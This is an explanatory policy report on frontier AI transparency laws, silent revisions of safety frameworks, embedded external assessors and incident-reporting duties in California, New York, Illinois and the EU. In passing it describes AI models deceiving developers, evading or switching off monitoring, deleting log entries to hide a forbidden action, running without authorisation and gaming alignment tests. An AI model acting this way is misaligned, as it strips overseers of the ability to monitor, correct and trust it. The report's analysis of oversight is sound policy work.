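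Boilerplate, standard wording that satisfies a rule but gives the reader almost no information, is already common under another Californian law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that Google had posted one brief statement to cover all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. OpenAI's statement was also vague. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three and tried to address every item in the law.

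A complete report can still describe poor tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting tests of AI models, warns about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high score for complete documentation as proof that its tests were rigorous. Anyone with a checklist can confirm that a model report includes a section on biological risk, but it takes an expert to judge whether the tests in that section were demanding.

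### How promises weaken after publication

A framework that was precise when published may become less precise later. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, including old copies from the Internet Archive, and followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firmly it bound them, what they had to disclose or what followed from a test result.

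About 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them into another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If those additions are counted, those 230 changes make up a little under half of all material changes.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would have learned of each change. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these and, for another 134, named the general subject but not what had happened to the particular commitment. The stricter definition of a silent change covers both groups, which make up 252 changes or 64 per cent of the total, while the more lenient one covers only the 118, or 30 per cent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

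On the stricter definition, 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. In one case, Google DeepMind changed a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

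SB 53's requirement to justify changes has not visibly reduced the silent share so far. On the stricter definition, that share was 60 per cent in three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect or made things worse. A company can also explain why it changed its framework without listing what it changed.

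The 30 per cent figure is more reliable than the 64 per cent one. Zhu used language models to help classify the changes and check the results. Their classifications usually matched on whether an account had mentioned a change at all, but often differed on whether it had announced the change fully or only in part. No second person coded the changes independently. Zhu does not infer a motive, because the staff who write a changelog may simply be more interested in what they have added.

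### Complaints under SB 53

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said the framework required special safeguards for such models, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

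OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were necessary only for high-risk models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's report. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on substitute measures and expert judgement.

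Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any doubt before the release. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Outsiders in this dispute could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promise only because the documents describing both were public. But OpenAI had written the promise, interpreted it, and published the interpretation alongside the model whose release depended on it. Unless a court rules on what the promise means, OpenAI's interpretation stands in practice.

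The group's next complaint, in September 2026, required less interpretation. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its new Astra models. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Anyone can check whether a promised document exists, so a rule that names specific documents is easier to enforce than one that depends on how a safeguard is interpreted.

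California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cybersecurity incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. If the state can prove this kind of deception, public statements about safety will carry a real legal risk.

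### Mines, data breaches and hospitals

These disputes are about whether companies kept their promises, not whether publication made anyone safer. SB 53's effect on safety will be difficult to measure because the law covered the large developers all at once, leaving few similar companies for comparison. Researchers have more evidence about older disclosure laws in other fields.

The most encouraging evidence comes from mining. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial law, has required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in those reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law only added another place to see them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, a 2017 paper by the accounting scholar Hans Christensen and three colleagues, compared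 these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file.

Citations for safety violations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, relative to the other mines. This comparison helps separate the new law's effect from that of the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people in April 2010 and drew attention to safety across the industry. Companies might have lowered their injury figures by reporting fewer injuries, but citations, which government inspectors issue, also fell. Christensen and colleagues found signs that pressure from investors contributed to the change. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that improving safety reduced output per worker.

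Laws on data breaches had a smaller effect. California's law, which took effect in 2003, was the first to make organisations tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Other states followed at different times, which let Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compare states with and without a law, using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Their 2011 paper, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

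Such a fall could occur because companies protect data better to avoid the embarrassment of a notice, or because people who receive one watch their bank accounts or block new credit. The estimate is less certain than the mining result, because an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The data also include only the thefts that victims noticed and reported. A notice may prompt someone to report a theft that would otherwise have gone uncounted, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

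Hospital report cards show how publication can do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. David Dranove and three other economists studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using national Medicare insurance records for elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They tracked all heart attack patients as well as those who had bypass surgery, because a hospital can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack.

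Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients, compared with surgeons in other states. Patients also ended up in hospitals better suited to their needs, which was one of the report cards' intended effects. But spending rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

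Surgeons may be tempted to turn away very ill patients because doing so lowers their death rates. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 1 per cent die, and 20 very ill ones, of whom 10 per cent die. The overall death rate is 2.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns away half of the very ill patients, the rate falls to 2 per cent without any improvement in skill. Adjusting for illness removes much of this advantage, but surgeons can still gain by turning away patients with signs of danger that the official formula leaves out.

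### Readers who can act and measures that are hard to game

Differences between these cases help explain the results. Investors could compare mines' citations and sell their shares, and people whose data had leaked could block new credit. Inspectors whom the companies did not control supplied some of the numbers in the mining reports. Surgeons, by contrast, could improve their published results by choosing different patients.

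Frontier developers' documents still contain little that readers can compare. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law's transparency as only partial, because the law produces plenty of disclosure but does not check whether readers understand it. Two companies can use the word "high" for different levels of risk. A business customer choosing between their models would learn more from results on the same test than from two long frameworks with different definitions.

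Regulators could make some documents easier to use at little expense. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A redline, a copy of the document with all edits marked, would be a good start, though readers would still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic published one for five of the seven revisions of its main framework, but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes counted as silent under the stricter definition.

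Risk tests are easier to game than mine citations, because the developer usually chooses the test and decides how thoroughly to run it. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts. A developer that tries ten times has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, compared with 87 per cent for one that tries a hundred times. The less thorough developer could honestly report that it saw no sign of the danger, and its model would look safer.

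Readers could see this difference if the model report gave the number of attempts. Wan and colleagues found that companies often disclosed too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. Even with a fuller description, a developer could save effort in ways the report did not cover, such as by using less skilled testers. Outside experts with access to the model could repeat the test and try harder.

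## What governments receive in confidence and how it is checked

Outside experts can repeat a risk test only if they know how the developer ran it, and some of that detail is too dangerous to publish. The full record of a test for biological weapons risk may contain working instructions for a weapon, and a list of weak points in a company's network would help anyone trying to steal its models. Developers also want to protect commercial secrets, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as an example.

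Some of the most severe risks may arise long before a model's release, while the company is using it only internally, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, a lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, gives the example of a model that starts running without authorisation inside the company or tries to corrupt its successor. A public report on an unreleased model would also show rivals what the company was developing.

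Confidential filing prevents most of the competitive harm from disclosure, so a developer has less to lose by being candid. But it also keeps the filings from outside groups such as The Midas Project, which compared OpenAI's promises with its conduct, so officials have to make such comparisons themselves.

### Risks from models used inside the company

California requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule themselves, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In New York, they need the Department of Financial Services to agree to a different schedule, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

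Suppose a company lets an unreleased model write and run code on its servers. Its staff might assess whether the model could switch off the software that monitors it, and conclude that the risk is low because a second system keeps separate records. The state would receive a summary of the assessment, perhaps a page long. SB 53 does not specify what the summary must contain or let the emergency office demand the full assessment. But the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies, so a developer could face a penalty for reporting a low risk when its staff had found a high one.

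Under SB 53, only officials who need the summaries may see them, and a journalist could not obtain one because they are exempt from public-records requests. New York's department may share the summaries it receives with other government bodies, including the attorney general, who could compare them with a company's public statements.

### Notices and document requests in Europe

A European provider may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training a model. It must do so within two weeks of the model meeting the systemic-risk condition or of learning that the model will meet it. A company that has budgeted for 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold, knows well before training ends that its model will meet the condition. The provider can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify the Commission,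 the Commission can classify the model itself. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, but it does not have to publish the notices.

Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and gives its test results. A signatory may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before officials see the complete reasoning.

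Unlike California's emergency office, the Commission can also ask for more information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require documents and information from a provider by a deadline. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. A provider that refuses, or sends incomplete or misleading documents, risks the same fines as for other breaches.

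Members of the public can request documents that the Commission holds, but the Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation. An overriding public interest in disclosure can defeat a refusal, so in principle these documents are less protected than they would be under California's outright exemption.

### The lapsed American reports on training runs and computing clusters

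President Biden's 2023 order gathered similar information for the federal government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Besides the reports on training runs, the order required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the Department of Commerce. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading AI chip at the time.

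A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would take about 12 days to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model. Chips rarely do useful work at full capacity, and at 40 per cent the run would take 29 days. Officials who knew where the clusters were would therefore know who could train a frontier model within a month, even if no one had reported a training run.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report each quarter any activity above either threshold, including activity planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security, ownership of the model weights and safety tests. The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential unless the president decided that withholding them was against the interest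 of national defence. Trump revoked the order before the department made the rule final. The state laws do not require advance notice of a particular training run.

### Audits required by law and promised to the White House

In all these filings, companies describe their own risks. An audit is the obvious way to check these descriptions, but Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires one. Its auditors are allowed to see the unredacted documents, so they should be able to tell whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework.

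The quality of the tests is harder to audit. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with settled accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. A good score on an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, may show only that the model learned to game the test during training. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence itself transparent, because nobody can build safety standards on judgements whose basis is hidden. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful about verification, but they too think California needs a stronger supply of capable assessors.

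The federal government has asked for auditors through voluntary commitments rather than a law. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

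### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Unlike evaluators who only test a finished model shortly before release, embedded evaluators can also see whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal uses and how staff respond to a warning.

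In October Anthropic gave this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

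Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access too, but the programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

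| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a separate test of its monitoring is planned | Its own findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
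| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in most detail. The nonprofit's staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand. They can read the raw reasoning that models produce before answering and records of earlier tests. They can request more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

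The ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps from the public much of what an embedded assessor is there to find. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but its public results will cover only released models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce does not list any government as a recipient.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. Software companies commonly ask for such delays when someone finds a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that a company's tests miss deceptive behaviour, since customers may want to know that before they rely on the model.

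METR and Transluce, both nonprofits, do not charge for this work. METR received only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and Transluce is receiving only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. METR relies on funders, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Goodfire is a company, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

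### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR's first large assessment at Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. If models do much of the work to build their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than safety staff or legislators expect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

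METR shared its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. The terms of METR's work, which began in August, let Anthropic remove any non-public information. In October, Anthropic described narrower categories of information it could remove, and later reports will show whether these leave more evidence in.

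METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

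That small difference in wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

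In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December but accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. The report came from a voluntary assessment, which gave the committee no right to read it. The European Commission could have used its power to request documents if it needed them to assess compliance with the AI Act.

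### How much a state office can check

A small office can easily read the summaries. If eight companies qualified as large frontier developers and each sent four summaries a year, the office would receive 32, or about one every 11 days. One official could read them all, notice missed deadlines, and ask a company why its account of the risk had not changed after it began using a much more capable model.

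Checking whether a summary is right takes far more work than checking that it was filed and is consistent. METR's assessment at Anthropic covered a single question and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. A state doing the same for eight companies every quarter would need about 17 full-time specialists and access that California's law does not provide. A state office is therefore more likely to catch a missing or inconsistent summary than a mistaken one.

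New York is better placed to build a larger team because large developers pay for its new office, which therefore does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money. The office still has to compete with the developers for staff. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues now works at California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI.

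Giving more people access to sensitive material also gives attackers more places to steal it from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A state office holding full assessments from every developer would be a more valuable target.

### Whether an assessor can be independent by consent

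Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank cannot send its examiners home, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic had already shown that outside testing depended on its agreement. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

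Gyges also doubts METR's independence because of its personal ties to AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. OpenAI's programme includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address part of this concern. But frontier AI safety is a small field, and a rule that excluded everyone with friends at a developer might exclude many of the people able to do the work.

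METR's conduct so far counts against the strongest version of this criticism. It published the view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, criticised the wording of the company's public report and said how much evidence was missing. But Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions on acceleration, and METR judged the immediate danger low. A finding that gave the company reason to cancel a profitable release would be a harder test, because the assessor might worry about losing access to the next model.

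An assessor's right to describe the limits of its assessment offers some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakened the conclusions. Readers who know that an assessor has this right can be suspicious of a refusal, as Grossman's buyer is suspicious of a seller who won't say how many apples are in the box. But they still cannot tell whether the missing evidence was alarming or merely useful to competitors.

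Assessors also need some influence over what a company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions. The board committee that receives Transluce's unredacted findings could press OpenAI to act on them, but the terms Transluce describes do not require it to do so.

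## How an incident-reporting duty works

Auditors and embedded assessors work inside a company at prearranged times and may not be there when a model does something dangerous. The government then relies on the developer to report it. The most important part of a reporting duty is the trigger, the legal definition of which events the developer must report. The law must also specify when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts, what the report contains, who receives it, and who else may see it later.

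### What counts as an incident in California

In SB 53 the California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that leads to death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

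A company must report theft of weights or loss of control only if it kills or injures at least one person. Harm from a catastrophic risk is reportable even without injuries if it includes more than a billion dollars in property damage. Deception of the developer is the only event on the list that a company must report even if no harm has occurred.

These limits exclude some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt as a result. The deception clause applies only when a model deceives its own developer, so it does not cover a model that deceives a customer. The developer also has to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and the law includes no method for measuring that.

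SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, so that a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage. If thieves used stolen weights to empty bank accounts, that would be a critical safety incident under those provisions, but the developer would not have to report it unless the losses were large enough to count as a catastrophe.

Neither California nor the EU requires reports of near misses or combines related incidents that are too small to report individually, according to a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues. If a model helped 60 criminals kill one person each in separate attacks, the total would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths, but no single attack would.

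### From discovery to the annual summary

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer notices gaps in the records a company uses to monitor an internal coding model. By Thursday the engineer's team has good evidence that the model deleted entries during ordinary work to hide a forbidden action. The following Tuesday, a safety committee concludes that this behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk.

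California gives the company 15 days to report the incident after "discovering" it, but the law does not define "discovering". The report is due on 16 March if discovery means noticing the gaps, or on 24 March if it means the committee's conclusion. Under the second reading, the company could have gained more time by holding the meeting later.

The state's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the company to explain the cause or describe its response. If the company learns more, it may amend the report but does not have to. Staff could fill in the form in an afternoon, so the 15 days mainly give the company time to investigate and decide whether the event qualifies.

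The Office of Emergency Services must review the report. The office or the attorney general may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first give serious weight to trade secrets, public safety and security. Other developers are not on that list, though their models might behave the same way. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request.

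The office then includes the incident in its next anonymised annual summary. If it issues these summaries each January, legislators would read about the March incident ten months later. The office may publish little more than a count of incidents, because the law covers so few companies that even a short description could reveal which one was involved.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The authority could be the police or another public safety agency rather than the emergency office.

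### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois use the same trigger as California, although an earlier version of New York's law set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

Both states allow 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they are clearer about when that period starts. In New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, it starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The coding model's developer arguably had such a belief on Thursday 4 March. Its report would then be due on Sunday 7 March, two days before the committee met, and postponing the meeting would not extend the deadline.

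In Illinois, the deadline also starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Every report there goes directly to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can sue developers. New York's office only has to consider passing reports to the attorney general. Both states keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

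New York's first annual summary is due in January 2028, a year after its law takes effect. The office must use the summary to recommend any changes it thinks the law needs, so officials can tell legislators each year if the reporting trigger misses important events. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but the law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

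If a federal reporting rule at least as strict existed, California and New York could both let developers follow it instead of the state rule. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so its emergency office might not learn of an incident unless federal officials shared the information.

### Europe's wider trigger and graded deadlines

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

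The EU and California require reports of different incidents. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the model's provider would probably have to report the death in the EU. California does not count one death as a catastrophe, so the developer would have to report it only if the developer had also lost control of the model or its weights. California would require a report about the coding model that deleted records, but the European definition would not cover that event because nobody was harmed. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European definition rests mainly on harm that has already occurred and leaves out near misses.

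The duty itself is in Article 55. Besides reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, providers of models with systemic risk must keep track of them, document them and report possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The article sets no number of days for a report. The EU's code of practice fills that gap with deadlines that depend on the harm, as set out in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

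- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The time limit for reporting starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Companies must report a power failure sooner than a death, perhaps because officials can still limit the damage from a failing grid. Article 3(49) does not include cybersecurity breaches in its list of harms, so it is unclear whether a company must report a breach that has not led to one of those harms.

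The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). It requires much more information than California's form. In the initial report, the company must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence. It must also describe its response and recommend any action the authorities should take. If it does not yet know something, it can say so.

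The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and submit a final version within 60 days of doing so. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, which can include data on near misses. The AI Office therefore receives data on near misses only when they are connected to an incident that caused harm.

The Commission also expects providers to record relevant information before anything goes wrong, because the evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten. It says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to European rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but questions whether the principle will hold in practice.

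Companies that have not signed the code don't have to follow its timetable, but they must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline starts | Discovery of the incident | Decision that an incident occurred, or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
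| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |

### Europe's separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act contains another reporting duty, which is easy to confuse with the one in Article 55 because both use the same definition of a serious incident. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Their providers normally report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death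 and 15 for most other incidents.

This duty already formally applies. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept its general start date of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). However, the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

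The amendments also changed who receives some of these reports. A company that makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it will usually report to the AI Office instead of national authorities (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The AI Office could then compare incidents in a company's products with incidents involving its models.

Draft guidance on Article 73 from September 2025 gives some indication of how the Commission reads the shared definition. In one example, an AI system indirectly causes harm by misreading a medical scan, which leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Under the draft, serious harm to health includes a temporary impairment or a hospital stay. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that the draft excludes harm from incorrect or unexpected use. If officials took the same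 view of general-purpose models, providers could try to avoid reporting some kinds of misuse, though they would find it hard to argue that cyberattacks are unexpected.

### Fitting the design to the purpose

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American fields, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare. It distinguishes between systems that help people learn from failures and systems that hold companies accountable. Few systems do both, because the two aims often require opposite design choices. For example, an engineer who wants to help others avoid a mistake may not report it if the report goes to an agency that can fine the company.

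The purpose of a reporting rule can strongly affect what companies must report. China's August 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems. Because one aim of the regulation is to control what AI systems produce, a company may have to report text even if it has injured nobody.

A reporting system meant for learning should collect near misses as well as accidents, because near misses are more common and can have the same causes. Reports should explain those causes, and the recipient should share the lessons with other developers. The system should also accept reports from many kinds of people. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft, in which air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the federal database and added details to another 7 per cent. Developers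 also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. California lets the public report incidents, but its emergency office does not have to review those reports.

A reporting duty meant for enforcement must be compulsory, with a precise trigger and a recipient that has the power to investigate. The authorities need to know which company was responsible and to have the evidence intact. Article 73 therefore requires a provider to inform the authorities before changing a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Illinois's decision to send every report to the attorney general also suits enforcement, though it may make developers more guarded about what they write.

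In an emergency, speed matters most, so the report should go to people who can act immediately, and it should tell them what is happening, who is in danger and how to stop it. Questions of cause and blame can be left for later. Wei and Heim do not cover emergencies, but the California Legislature justified its reporting duty partly by saying that prompt reports would help the government respond to emerging threats. Sending reports to an emergency office fits that aim, but a 15-day deadline is too long for it, and most of the triggers apply only after somebody has been harmed. Only the 24-hour notice seems designed for an emergency.

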